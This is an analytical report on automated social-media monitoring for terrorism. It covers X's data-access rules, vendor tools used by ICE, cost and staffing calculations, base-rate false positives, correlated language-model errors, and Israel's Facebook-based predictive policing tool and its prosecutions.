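Of these uses, gauging public reaction fits X's rules most easily. X permits analysis of totals if the analyst stores no usernames or other personal data, and it suggests its random samples as a way to "monitor general sentiment". It is less clear whether X would allow detecting attacks, because it praises the use of its data to track earthquakes and floods but bans alerts about "sensitive events" such as protests. *Restricted use cases for Twitter content*, the version of the ban that the data company Meltwater gives its customers, includes "security threats" in the same list.

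Identifying people before they attack is against X's rules, which ban tracking users, profiling individuals and inferring someone's political beliefs, religion or involvement in a crime. X also restricts matching an account to a real person without their consent.

Another clause requires developers to make reasonable efforts to delete their copies of any post that disappears from X, unless the law forbids deletion and X agrees in writing. Platforms often remove accounts that support armed groups, so anyone monitoring terrorism who followed the rule would keep losing the posts they most wanted to study.

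An officer can still open X and read it, and police with an investigation under way can ask X directly for information about particular accounts. The rules restrict bulk collection by software, which is the part of the proposal meant to save time.

### Access for researchers under EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives approved researchers a right of access to platform data. X's terms for this access let them use the data only for non-commercial study of "systemic risks in the European Union". They may share it only with people covered by their approved application, the regulator and others whom the Act permits, unless the law requires disclosure.

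A university team could probably use this route to study how terrorist propaganda spreads. It would not help a police force, which cannot have the researchers forward posts to its control room. A court might order a team to hand over what it had collected, but only long after the posts appeared.

### Buying access through a vendor

Many agencies buy a finished tool instead of dealing with the platforms. The vendor obtains the posts, combines them with other data and sells access to a search page. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, uses a tool called Tangles. The Israeli company Cobwebs made it before joining the American firm Penlink in July 2023, according to 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations*.

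ICE bought Tangles and a companion product, Webloc, in September 2025. Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) puts the price of the pair at $2 million, while an earlier Forbes report put ICE's total spending on the two products at more than $5 million. In Tangles, officers can put social media accounts on a watch list, try to identify faces in a picture and run sentiment analysis on a target's posts.

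The sentiment feature, unlike the one in Ngoge's prototype, only labels the writing of someone an officer has already chosen as a target. Even so, a negative score next to a suspect's name may look like evidence to an officer who does not know that sentiment is only loosely connected to stance.

Webloc makes up for the missing coordinates in posts with records from up to 500 million mobile devices, collected through phone apps and digital advertising, according to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026). Customers can follow movements up to three years back, but they still have to work out which phone belongs to which account. ICE needs no warrant for either product. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into purchases of Americans' location data.

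Accounts of the purchase describe what Tangles does with posts but not how Penlink gets them. A vendor might have X's written approval, buy posts from a licensed reseller or scrape them. If X objected, it would cut off the vendor, as Twitter did with Geofeedia, and the agency could switch to another supplier. Platform rules therefore limit police much less than they appear to, but they also make the data less dependable, because an agency could lose its feed in a dispute between the platform and the vendor.

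### The daily task in numbers

Scanning all of X every day might mean processing roughly 400 million public posts. That is Twitter's figure for 2013, but it is probably still the right order of magnitude, because X says its 1% sample delivers "many dozens" of posts a second, and 1% of 400 million a day is about 46 a second.

The monitor's keyword filter keeps 100,000 of these, or one in 4,000, which is about the most that X allows on pay-per-use. A language model processes each one. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The assumed usage is 300 tokens per post, including instructions, at 50 cents per million tokens. The model flags 1% of the posts, and an analyst takes three minutes to check each flag. Analysts spend six hours of an eight-hour shift on checking and cost $40 an hour.

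| Step | Amount per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the filtered posts | 100,000 posts | $500 |
| Running the language model | 30 million tokens | $15 |
| Checking the flags | 1,000 flags, 50 hours | $2,880 for nine analysts |

The model is by far the cheapest part. Its price would have to reach about $17 per million tokens for reading a post to cost as much as buying it. Nearly all the money goes on staff, and keeping nine analysts on duty every day, including weekends, requires at least thirteen.

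The number of analysts needed depends heavily on the share of posts that the model flags. If it flagged 5% instead of 1%, the monitor would need 42 analysts a day. Even at 1%, buying the last hundred posts by the author of every flagged post would add 100,000 posts a day, which would double the bill and exceed X's monthly limit. A police force would need an Enterprise contract in any case, so these prices are only a guide.

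Dropping the keyword filter would avoid the misses it causes, but would leave too many flagged posts to review. Running the same model on all 400 million posts would cost $60,000 a day, which a rich government could afford. But at a 1% flag rate, the model would flag 4 million posts a day, and reviewing them would take more than 33,000 analysts. A model that flagged far fewer posts would reduce this workload, but a cheaper or faster one would not.

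Averages also understate the volume on the days that matter most. The Westgate attack produced more than 730,000 tweets in four days. Buying them all at X's present rate would cost $3,650 and use about a quarter of the monthly allowance. X can top up a customer's credit automatically, but no more than once every five minutes and not after the balance reaches zero. A small customer could therefore run out of credit and lose its feed in the middle of an attack.

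### ICE's round-the-clock teams

ICE's plans show how an agency would staff this kind of work. In autumn 2025 WIRED reported, based on federal contracting records, that ICE was asking companies whether they could supply nearly 30 contractors to search Facebook, TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and other platforms for leads on people to deport. ICE had not yet opened formal bidding. The report was reprinted as *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down*.

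The contractors would work at two centres. The one in Williston, Vermont, would have twelve contractors, including a programme manager and ten analysts. The one in Santa Ana, California, would have sixteen and run around the clock, with at least one senior analyst and three researchers always on duty.

Under the California plan, keeping four people on duty around the clock takes 4 × 168 = 672 hours a week, but sixteen people working 40 hours each supply 640. All sixteen would have to work 42 hours a week, with no holidays or sick leave, to meet the minimum.

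The draft papers would give contractors 30 minutes to research an urgent case (such as a suspected national security threat), an hour for a high-priority case and until the end of the working day for the rest. ICE expected contractors to meet the deadline in at least 75% of cases, and the best to reach about 95%. It set aside more than $1 million a year for software and asked bidders how they would use artificial intelligence.

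Half an hour per case is ten times the three minutes per flag in the calculation above. With four people on duty, each working alone, Santa Ana could finish at most 192 urgent cases a day. That is feasible because the contractors would start from tips and names, not a stream of posts. They would look up one person at a time in social media and commercial databases of phone bills, vehicle registrations and property records, then write a file that a field office could use to plan an arrest.

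The best-documented plan for continuous monitoring thus avoids the hardest step in Ngoge's proposal, picking a few relevant messages out of millions. ICE argued that its earlier methods, which left out social media, had "limited success", and for finding a known person's aliases or whereabouts this is believable. It is not evidence that scanning finds unknown attackers. (ICE had separately floated a system to detect "negative sentiment" towards the agency itself.)

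Under the limits in the papers, contractors would work from what is already visible and may not create fake profiles, interact with people online or store personal data on their own networks.

### What no public feed contains

Even the full stream covers only public posts on one platform, leaving out direct messages and posts from private accounts. Shamsud-Din Jabbar announced his New Orleans attack in videos on Facebook, so someone monitoring every post on X would not have seen them.

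People who plan an attack together have good reason to use private groups or encrypted apps, where only the participants can read the messages. Removing accounts from open platforms can also push people towards less visible channels. After Twitter suspended large numbers of Islamic State supporters in 2015 and 2016, many moved to Telegram, a messaging app with both public channels and private groups. Removal does not always have this effect, and propaganda tends to stay where outsiders can find it. Al-Shabaab kept returning to Twitter in 2013, presumably because it wanted an audience, and Riabi and colleagues were able to include Telegram posts in their collection of extremist writing. Researchers cannot count messages they cannot see, so nobody can say with confidence how much planning has moved out of sight.

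Agencies need other tools to read private messages. In September 2024, ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli company whose spyware can reportedly break into messaging apps, including WhatsApp and Signal. The Biden White House soon froze the contract, and ICE revived it in August 2025. This kind of spyware works on one phone at a time, so an agency must already suspect someone before it can read their messages.

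## False alarms when the thing sought is rare

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one web document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, and posts that bear on an actual attack must be far rarer. The base rate of something is its share of everything examined. When it is very low, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless posts that the program flags:

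precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a program examines 10 million posts a day and 100 of them concern an attack, a base rate of 0.001%. If the program has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 90 of the 100 relevant posts and about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

The same program would look excellent on a balanced test set of 1,000 relevant posts and 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag 900 of the relevant posts and about one harmless one, a precision of 99.9%.

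Raising recall hardly helps, because precision would still be only 1% even if the program found all 100 relevant posts. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. For half the flags to be right, the program could wrongly flag only about 90 of the 10 million posts, or one harmless post in 111,000.

### Published versions of the calculation

Critics of counter-terrorism software have made this argument for over twenty years. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, gave it its most dramatic figure, a billion false alarms for every plot uncovered. He counted every e-mail, phone call and purchase in the United States as something the system must examine. Two years later Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, kept the same error rates but assumed far fewer events, and the figure fell to 10 million. (He says this means 270,000 false alarms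 a day, but 10 million a year is about 27,000 a day.)

Other calculations count people. Techdirt's *Why Requiring Social Networks To Monitor Posts To Spot Terrorists Will Make It Even Harder To Catch Them* (2014) reports one for Britain by the data strategist Duncan Ross. Kim Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, gave a US Senate committee a similar example but argued that critics draw the wrong conclusion from it.

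| Calculation | What the program screens | Real cases | False positive rate | False alarms per real case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 2005 | 1 trillion events a year | 10 plots | 1% | 1 billion |
| Schneier, 2007 | 1 billion events a year | 1 plot | 1% | 10 million |
| Ross, in Techdirt | About 60 million people | 100 terrorists | 0.1% | 600 |
| Taipale | 300 million people | 3,000 terrorists | 0.1% | 100 |

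The results differ so much mainly because the writers count different things. Schneier treats each event as a separate possible plot that police must investigate. A real plot would leave many traces, and an officer who cleared one person could dismiss all of that person's flagged purchases at once, so his figure of a billion is surely too high. Timme Bisgaard Munk's *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (2017) reviews the literature and concludes that algorithms do not work for detecting terrorists. The ratio in the title would follow if, for example, a program wrongly flagged 1% of people and one person in ten million was a terrorist. Ross and Taipale both assume terrorists are much more common than that.

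Even the lowest figure, 100 false alarms for each terrorist found, means that 99% of the people flagged are innocent. These writers chose their error rates for illustration, but a real system had a similar one. Skynet, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program, searched mobile phone records in Pakistan for people who behaved like terrorist couriers. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, leaked slides listed a false positive rate of 0.18% if the agency accepted missing half of its targets. Among the 55 million people in its records, that rate gives about 99,000 false alarms. The slides probably date from 2011 or 2012, and nobody outside the agency knows what it did with the results.

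### Too few attackers to learn from

Skynet's developers had seven known terrorists to work with. They trained the program on six, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh from a random sample of 100,000 phone users. Finding one more or one fewer of the seven changes the measured recall by 14 percentage points, so a recall of one half is a very rough estimate.

More data of the usual kind would not solve this. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, argue that attackers differ so much in motive, planning and communication that each known case is an isolated point. A program could describe each person in more detail, but then it would need many more cases to learn which details matter. With enough details, some will match the known attackers by chance, such as shoe size in the paper's example. The program would then do well on its training data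 and badly on the public. The paper also includes a base-rate calculation, in which a program that is 99.9% accurate misjudges 10,000 people in a population of 10 million.

The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) compares finding terrorists with tasks that software does well. Banks detect card fraud successfully because fraud is common, and a phone call to the customer settles most false alarms. Baggage scanners can learn because travellers constantly pack forbidden items, and an inspector can open the bag to see whether the machine was right. Software that looks for terrorists has few examples to learn from, and investigators can rarely check its alarms quickly. The Council expects false leads to exhaust any reasonable investigative budget, though it gives no false-alarm ratio of its own. It concludes that automated identification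 of terrorists is neither feasible nor desirable as a goal.

Taipale replies that software can look for the steps that lead up to attacks, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and attendance at training camps, which are more common than attacks. This is reasonable for police files and bank records, but public posts seldom document these steps. Language models also ease the shortage of examples, because they need none for training, but an agency still needs known cases to find out how many attackers such a model misses.

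### Flags as a first sift

Defenders of screening say a flag is only a reason to look again. Taipale accuses the critics of imagining one program that runs once over one database, with serious consequences for everyone it flags. He argues that a real system would work in stages, collecting more information at each stage about the fewer people who remain.

If the monitor in the example runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged posts, it flags 81 of the 90 relevant posts again (90 × 0.9) and 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones (10,000 × 0.001). Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, but the monitor misses nine more relevant posts, for a total of 19 out of 100. If this worked in practice, the base-rate objection would be much weaker.

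In *Information Awareness* (2003), Jensen, Rattigan and Blau tested two-pass screening in a simulation of 1,000 groups of five people, where about 2% of the groups were terrorist cells. The first pass gave everyone an imperfect suspicion score. The second replaced each person's score with the average of their own score and their contacts' scores. Innocent people who had scored high by accident mostly had low-scoring contacts, so their averages fell, and the second pass gave better results than the first at every threshold. A version that looked up contacts only for the top-scoring 2% and the people linked to them was less accurate, but needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

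In the simulation, one person in 50 was a terrorist, but Jensen and colleagues call even one in 10,000 an extremely high estimate for the United States. At one in 10,000, the better ranking would still help, but there would be about 200 times as many false alarms for each terrorist found as in the simulation. Jensen and colleagues also say that the method offers almost no advantage against lone attackers, and that terrorists could avoid leaving records of their contacts.

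They add that the simulation assumes errors fall on people at random. But a program is likely to make the same mistake about several members of one group. A circle of friends who all post angrily about a war might all score high, and averaging their scores would make each look more suspicious.

### Why a second check tends to repeat the first one's errors

The second check leaves only 10 false flags if the second program is no more likely to flag a harmless post that the first one flagged than any other harmless post. But the harmless posts that the first program flags are the difficult ones, such as jokes about bombs, quoted threats and news reports, and they are likely to be difficult for the second program too.

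Keyword filtering already serves as a first sift. Suppose the filter keeps 100,000 of the 10 million posts, including 80 of the 100 relevant ones. If the classifier still wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless posts, it would flag 72 relevant posts and 100 harmless ones. But almost every harmless post left contains a word like "bomb", so the classifier may wrongly flag a larger share of them. If it wrongly flags 2%, there will be about 2,000 false flags and the precision will be 3.5%.

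Using a different company's language model for the second check does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

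Taking a majority vote among many models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These studies did not test the flagging of threats. Nikolaev and Mattheis came closer. In their sample of documents that two models had both accepted as extremist, only a third were actually extremist. A second model can still be worth running, since it removes some errors with little effort. But if it cleared 90% of the false flags in the example instead of 99.9%, 1,000 would remain alongside the 81 correct flags, and precision would be 7.5%.

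Analysts are not automatically independent either, because someone who opens a post marked "possible threat" already knows the program's answer and has only the same few words to judge it by. Officers also have an incentive to agree with the program, since one who clears a future attacker faces disgrace, while one who passes on a joke loses little. South Yorkshire Police received Paul Chambers's tweet about the airport even though the manager who assessed it had rated it non-credible. Still, the National Research Council says human judgement can dramatically reduce the rate of errors, and it insists that no one should arrest, search or deny rights to a person on a data-mining result alone.

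According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the EU's highest court allows automated screening of air passenger records and also relies on human review, among other conditions, to control false positives.

An agency can make the human check more independent by hiding the program's score, mixing in random unflagged posts so that analysts do not expect every item to be suspicious, and letting someone who knows the language and local slang decide. New facts, such as Chambers's flight booking, help the analyst most, but collecting them means looking into the person's life. A staged system therefore reduces false accusations partly by investigating more innocent people. In the example, it would investigate the people who wrote up to 10,000 harmless posts a day.

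### Spotting an event instead of a person

Detecting an attack under way avoids much of this problem because it only requires noticing that many flagged posts have arrived at once, not deciding whether any particular author is dangerous.

At ten million posts a day, or about 6,900 a minute, the program in the example would produce about seven false flags in a normal minute. If an attack led 50 witnesses to post in the same minute, the program would flag about 45 of those posts. An alarm set at 30 flags a minute would catch this, and if false flags were independent of each other, they would almost never set it off by chance. A program could therefore be a good event detector even if 99% of its individual flags are wrong.

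False flags are not independent, because a new film, a rumour or a football match can produce a burst of them. A real alarm would therefore go off by mistake much more often than this calculation suggests. But a mistake usually leads only to a phone call or a wasted journey by a patrol car, and the alarm doesn't require keeping a file on anyone. A false alarm can do serious harm if armed officers arrive expecting a gunman, so it is sensible to phone the building first.

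Verhelst and colleagues write that software has done well at predicting where and when cars will be stolen, because there are many past thefts to learn from. They say it is much harder to predict who will commit a crime, especially a terrorist attack.

### Who receives the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The human labels in those collections already had the bias. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

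If 10% of harmless posts are in a dialect that a program wrongly flags twice as often as the rest, that dialect accounts for 18% of the false alarms. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested are now old, and a language model that works from written instructions does not depend on the same labels. But the network that Riabi and colleagues trained in 2024 still scored lower on Arabic posts than on English or French ones, although the posts also differed in other ways.

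In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a mistranslated Facebook post. The man, who worked at the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit in the West Bank, had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with a caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Jacob Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, writes that police suspected him of incitement and that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. They realised their mistake only while interrogating him, and then released him. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* says that the questioning lasted several hours and that Facebook apologised.

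Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, tried to explain the error. The man had written a short colloquial form, literally something like "may He give them a morning", which differs by one letter from a verb meaning "slaughter". One reader suggested that the form was rare in the formal Arabic the software had learned from. Speakers of dialects that seldom appear in training text face this risk more than others.

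The photograph made the mistake worse. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the officers took the picture as support for the translation. But the man worked on a building site, where bulldozers are common, so the picture was hardly evidence at all. Current translation software would probably handle this caption correctly, but rare errors can still be numerous. Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day in 2017, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*. If the software had turned one harmless post in a million into a threat, it would have produced 4,500 false threats a day.

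People whom an agency watches more closely set off more false alarms, even if the program treats everyone alike. Marco Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 details about each person, such as places visited. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each suspicious detail, so the average innocent person has five matches. The system flags anyone with at least 15. Because any 15 of the 1,000 will do, it flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, even though the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular details is close to zero.

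Suppose the agency collects twice as much about one neighbourhood, so that innocent residents there average ten matches. By the same formula, the chance that one of them reaches 15 rises from 0.02% to about 8%. Varying the threshold with the amount of data would reduce the gap, but the agency would have to know how unequal its collection was. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, adds that unequal surveillance can lower the best precision that any classifier could achieve with the data.

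### What a flag costs

For the person flagged, the consequences range from a stranger reading their old posts, which is itself an intrusion, to arrest. The National Research Council says that further investigation necessarily means examining private information, and may bring inconvenience and loss of freedoms. Many people may accept some of this. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* found surprisingly high acceptance of false positives in two travel settings. But travellers expect border checks, and people may feel differently about checks on their posts.

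At three minutes a flag, checking the 10,090 daily flags in the example would take about 500 hours, or six hours a day for each of 84 analysts. Each analyst would read about 120 posts a day and find roughly one that mattered. Their attention could easily lapse, and the relevant posts they missed would lower the recall of the whole system below that of the program.

Agencies have had trouble with much smaller numbers. Schneier cites a New York Times report that the NSA's eavesdropping programme sent out thousands of tips a month, and says that every one was a false alarm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, ordered agents to follow up every terrorism lead. The political scientist John Mueller says in the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript* that the bureau had previously sorted leads and discarded the worst. A rule like that removes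 the human filter on which the staged system depends, and leaves agents less time for better leads.

### Why silence is not reassurance

An agency can take reassurance from a monitor that finds nothing only if the monitor would probably have detected a planned attack. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is planning an attack in a city, that 40% of such people post something relevant in public, and that the monitor catches 90% of those. The system then detects 36% of planned attacks. If it finds nothing, the chance that someone is planning an attack falls only from 1% to 0.64%. If the monitor caught only 15% of the relevant posters, which is the recall Ngoge reported for the Kenyan prototype (though for the wrong class of tweets), the system would detect 6% of planned attacks and the chance would fall only to 0.94%.

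Few agencies are likely to know their own recall. The National Research Council explains that an agency can estimate false positives by investigating a sample of the people it flags, but that missed cases are considerably harder to count because they are hidden among everyone else. In the example, the program misses ten relevant posts among the almost 10 million it leaves unflagged. Someone reading unflagged posts at random would have to read about a million to find one miss, which would take 50,000 hours at three minutes per post.

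An agency can estimate recall more easily by planting posts modelled on those of past attackers and counting how many the system flags. The Council recommends something similar for testing data-mining tools, but warns that historical cases do not cover unprecedented attacks. A system that flags every planted post could still miss an attacker who writes differently or never posts.

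## Flagging individuals before they attack: the Israeli case

In January 2016 the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence service, began using software to identify Palestinians who might be about to attack Israelis. The software scored people largely on their Facebook posts, and the agency acted on the scores. The fullest account is Nery Ramati's doctoral thesis at Dublin City University, *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025).

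Ramati learned of the tool by accident in February 2016, when he was a defence lawyer in the Israeli military courts near Ramallah and a family he did not know asked him to represent their 19-year-old son, Sohaib. Police had asked Sohaib whether he was planning an attack, which he denied. The indictment charged him with incitement over five Facebook posts praising dead attackers and did not mention a planned attack. None of the posts had more than about twenty likes. Ramati argued that the case was a mistake, but Sohaib stayed in custody. The judge called it "an artificial intelligence case" and said he had already had a few that week.

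For the thesis, Ramati interviewed two retired agents, whom he calls DB and BC. DB helped create the tool, and BC was a regional commander who helped evaluate its results. He also used articles written and interviews given by the officials who ran the project. In February 2021 he asked the army for the indictments, and it replied that searching 6,000 files would be an unreasonable use of resources. Ramati sued and won. The state appealed but then withdrew its appeal, and he received 254 indictments in December 2023.

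He never had access to the software, and he admits that years of opposing the security forces in court left him suspicious of them. To counter that suspicion, he first judged the tool by the agency's own definitions of an attack and an attacker. The officials who praise the tool are not neutral either, since three of them now work for security companies that sell similar products.

### Attackers without an organisation

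The agency counted 218 Palestinian attacks in September 2015 and 601 in October, including failed attempts and many petrol bombs. Stabbings rose from none to 37. Eleven Israelis and 37 Palestinians died in October, compared with no Israelis and two Palestinians in September.

The agency had long tracked organisations and cells through informers, backed by interrogations. The new attackers belonged to no organisation, and most were young people with no record of violence. Arik Barbing, a senior official in the agency's cyber unit, wrote that there was "no clear address that could be investigated". The army's night raids, which had worked against armed groups, did little to find these people before they attacked.

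Barbing listed seven causes of the violence, among them tension over the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, the 2014 Gaza war, unemployment and the constant presence of Israeli soldiers. Ramati notes that only the spread of social networks was new. The other causes affected so many people that they could not help an officer identify an attacker.

Facebook seemed to offer more specific information. The Algemeiner's *Israel's Latest Weapon Against Lone Terrorists* (2016), published while the tool was still being developed, explained that people who attack alone may tell no accomplices but still announce their intentions publicly online.

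### Building the tool

Nadav Argaman, a leading figure in the agency and soon its head, wanted the system built quickly. Sason Elia, who ran its information technology division, said he had two months. The agency worked with Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. The agents and officials describe roughly these steps:

1. The agency narrowed the population to men aged 16 to 25 who used social media, belonged to no armed organisation and lived in areas of intense conflict. This left about 200,000 people.
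2. It gathered what it had on recent individual attackers, including their posts, their movements before the attack and their personal connections.
3. The software built a model of a potential attacker from these cases, with some profiles of other kinds of attacker for contrast.
4. It gave each person it monitored a score and sent an alert if the score was high enough.
5. Agents marked the alerts as relevant or irrelevant, and the software used their answers to adjust.

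The conditions were unusually good. The agency had data on 149 people involved in 138 attacks, whereas the developers of the American Skynet program had data on seven known terrorists. If all 149 had come from the 200,000, about one person in 1,300 would have been an attacker within a few months, an extremely high rate by the standards of other countries.

The 149 examples were weaker training data than their number suggests. Only 22 of the people survived to be questioned, and only five of those had hurt anyone. The other 17 had been on their way to an attack, by their own account, or had been carrying a possible weapon at a checkpoint. One boy put down a knife at a checkpoint, raised his hands and told police that he wanted to go to prison. A model trained on such cases may learn to identify people who want to be arrested. The examples also mixed 67 knife attacks with 54 shootings and 17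 car attacks, which are probably committed by different kinds of people.

Accounts differ on what data the software used. Elia described a system that combined street cameras, text messages, phone calls and posts. DB said the ranking depended mainly on a person's latest activity on his computer, usually on his Facebook page. Ramati suspects that the software did little more than search public posts for terms its makers had chosen. He cites DB's remark that it produced about twenty names whether the situation was tense or calm.

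That evidence is weak, because a program that lists the twenty highest scores each day will always produce twenty names, however well it ranks people. But the fixed number does limit what an alert can mean, since on a quiet day the twentieth person listed might not be dangerous at all.

### What happened to the people it flagged

Elia boasted that warnings could reach soldiers or police within minutes. DB, BC and Barbing said that an agent assessed each alert first. DB recalled that the tool was at first "shooting all over the place", with dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant.

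The agency usually phoned the young man or his family to say it was watching. Sometimes it asked the Palestinian Authority's security forces to pick him up and talk to him for a few days. The agency reserved arrest and indictment for those it considered most dangerous. DB estimated that the tool identified about 2,000 people and that about 5% of them faced charges.

The phone call comes closest to what supporters of monitoring have in mind. In *Social Media*, a presentation from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Michael Wolfowicz calls it a "mostly non-invasive" method that offers a small window for intervention and prevention. If the agency is wrong, a call does far less damage than prison, but an innocent person still learns that an intelligence service is reading his posts.

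The agents' review was also weaker than it sounds. BC said their job was to decide who had ranked high by mistake, and "the rest we would just approve". Agents therefore treated a high-ranked person as a suspect unless they found a reason not to. Ramati argues that this was part of the tool's appeal, because it relieved agents of the moral burden of deciding which young men who had done nothing yet to treat as future attackers.

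### The 104 indictments

None of the indictments states that software had identified the defendant, so Ramati had to infer which defendants it had identified. He excluded indictments from before January 2016 and those in which someone else had testified against the defendant before the arrest. That left 154, all of which included an incitement charge and mentioned Facebook.

During the same period, Arabic-speaking soldiers searched Facebook by hand for influential people who encouraged violence. Ramati used three features to tell the two groups apart.

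| | Army search | Agency's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Often over 1,000 friends, plus followers | A few hundred friends at most |
| Posts | Many, with wide circulation | Few, with little response |
| Content | Mostly news of attacks and calls to action | Personal feelings, martyrdom or weapons, often just before the arrest |

Ramati assigned an indictment to a group only if it matched at least two of that group's features and clearly matched none of the other's. He attributed 104 indictments to the tool and 41 to the army, and left nine undecided. He could not check this against any official record, but 104 is close to DB's estimate of 5% of 2,000, or 100. The method makes some apparent findings circular. For example, Ramati reports that the tool picked people who were not very popular online, but he had used low popularity to identify the tool's cases.

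The 104 indictments cite 614 posts, about six per defendant. Words for "martyr" and "martyrdom" appear 305 times, three times as often as "God". The pictures mostly show dead attackers, weapons, and the leaders or emblems of armed organisations. One defendant posted a picture captioned "I'm the next martyr". Another indictment was based on a single post with ten likes.

The Arabic word for martyr, *shahid*, covers anyone killed by Israeli forces, including bystanders, whereas Hebrew speakers use it for suicide attackers. Israelis killed 140 Palestinians in the six months after the violence began, compared with 18 in the six months before. Many people therefore had reason to use the word in mourning. Ramati thought Sohaib's posts were typical of almost any young Palestinian at the time.

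Many of the posts also call martyrs or their deaths "beautiful". Ngoge's program might well have scored these posts as positive, but the agency's tool seems to have screened for a stance, admiration for attackers.

All the defendants were males aged 16 to 23, although 7% of actual attackers were over 25 and 5% were women. The difference may reflect whom the agency chose to monitor.

### Incitement charges and detention without trial

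Posting about martyrs is not evidence of planning an attack, so prosecutors charged the defendants with incitement. Israel's civil courts require a real likelihood that the words will influence others, but its military courts do not. Defendants in 97 of the 104 cases accepted a plea bargain while in custody, and only seven cases produced a reasoned decision.

When deciding on bail, the military appeal court considered how many people had seen the posts and how much influence the writer had. The tool tended to flag people with small audiences, which weakened the prosecution's case that they were dangerous inciters. The court began releasing some of them.

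In a case against a man named Hamed, prosecutors responded with an expert opinion from the agency, which had studied 156 attacks by individuals in 2015. In 115 of them the attacker had been active on social media, and 73 attackers had posted "abnormal and extreme" statements. The judge observed that more than half of the attackers had posted nothing extreme, and that the figures did not show that posts caused attacks. He asked whether prosecuting young people for posts was like searching for a lost coin under a lamp because the light is better there.

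The opinion also lacked the number that matters most for prediction, which is how many people wrote such things and never attacked anyone. Elia himself spoke of half a million people who had posted that they wanted to kill Jews. A later study by Israel's Public Security Ministry and the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism has the same gap. According to Ynetnews' *Study suggests most lone-wolf terrorists can be stopped before attack*, 60% of those who attacked alone from 2015 to 2017 had posted something that could have pointed to their intentions. This is good evidence that many attackers post beforehand, but it does not show that anyone could have picked them out.

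The judge's doubts changed little for the defendants. BC said the agency understood the court's difficulty but "did not care how they were arrested". When the appeal court ordered a release, prosecutors asked it to delay the release while the army considered administrative detention, imprisonment without trial on evidence that neither the detainee nor the lawyer may see. In one case the court gave prosecutors 72 hours.

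Defence lawyers stopped asking for bail because the army can keep renewing an administrative detention order, whereas a prison sentence has an end date. Only five of the 104 defendants received bail, all before the Hamed decision. The others spent nine to twelve months in prison under plea bargains or four to twelve months in administrative detention.

The total number of arrests over posts was larger. The Forward's *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks* cites a report by the Arab Center for Social Media Advancement that Israel arrested about 300 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem over Facebook posts in 2017. It is unclear how many of them the tool had flagged.

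### Did the tool find attackers before they acted?

None of the 104 indictments mentions a weapon, a farewell letter, a witness to a plan or a confession to planning an attack. Ramati finds this striking because the defendants were supposedly the most dangerous people on the list, and because about 97% of the agency's interrogations in the occupied territories end in a confession. He concludes that the tool's recommendations were probably not much better than a random sample of young men who fitted the initial profile.

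The way Ramati selected the indictments makes this conclusion less secure. He had already removed cases in which other people had testified before the arrest, and he kept only those with an incitement charge that mentioned Facebook. If the tool flagged a man and soldiers then found him with a weapon and a plan, prosecutors might have charged him with something else, and he would not appear among the 104. Nor would people whom the army detained without charge. DB said that some alerts led to immediate detention, for example when a man who fitted the profile suddenly shaved his beard and posted a new picture of himself.

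The indictments therefore show that about a hundred people went to prison over their posts, with no other evidence of a planned attack. They are weaker evidence that the tool never found a real attacker.

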